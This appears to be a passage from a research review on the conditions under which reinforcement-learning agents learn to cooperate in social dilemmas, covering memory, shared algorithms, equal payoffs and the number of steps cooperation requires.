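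**Agents remember past moves.** Agents cannot reciprocate without some record of the past, but they can cooperate without one, as memoryless Q-learners do. In controlled comparisons, longer memory has mixed effects. With a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.95, remembering two rounds instead of one reduced Q-learners' cooperation from 60 to 49 per cent at the usual exploration level, but raised it from 91 to 100 per cent with heavy exploration.

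**The agents share an algorithm.** Bertrand and colleagues' theorems depend on the agents sharing a table. For agents that only use the same method, the evidence is mostly a pattern in tournament results, where DUOS cooperated with copies of itself but did badly with most other shaping methods. In McAvoy and colleagues' study, by contrast, two selfish learners usually defected, while a selfish learner and a fairness learner usually cooperated. Unfamiliar partners can also be hard to predict. In Tobias Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful pricing algorithms learned Pavlov, but results varied greatly when the algorithms competed with people, who used many different strategies.

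**The players have equal roles.** Across studies, most successful cases use two players with identical payoffs. The closest controlled comparison varied the players' standards of fairness in an unequal Coin Game. Pairs with the same standard did far better than pairs with conflicting ones, which suggests that unequal roles are harmful mainly when they lead players to disagree about what is fair. RQA agents cooperated fully despite mildly unequal payoffs.

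**Cooperation may be more reliable when it takes few steps.** Independent learners often fail in Clean Up, where cooperating takes many steps. But Clean Up also has more players and makes free-riders harder to punish, so this too is only a correlation. LOQA succeeded less reliably on the largest Coin Game grid, which is closer to a controlled test, but there were only three runs. Wolfpack is evidence against this explanation, because agents learned to hunt together even though this was harder than hunting alone. So is the prisoner's dilemma, where selfish learners usually defect even though cooperating takes a single move.
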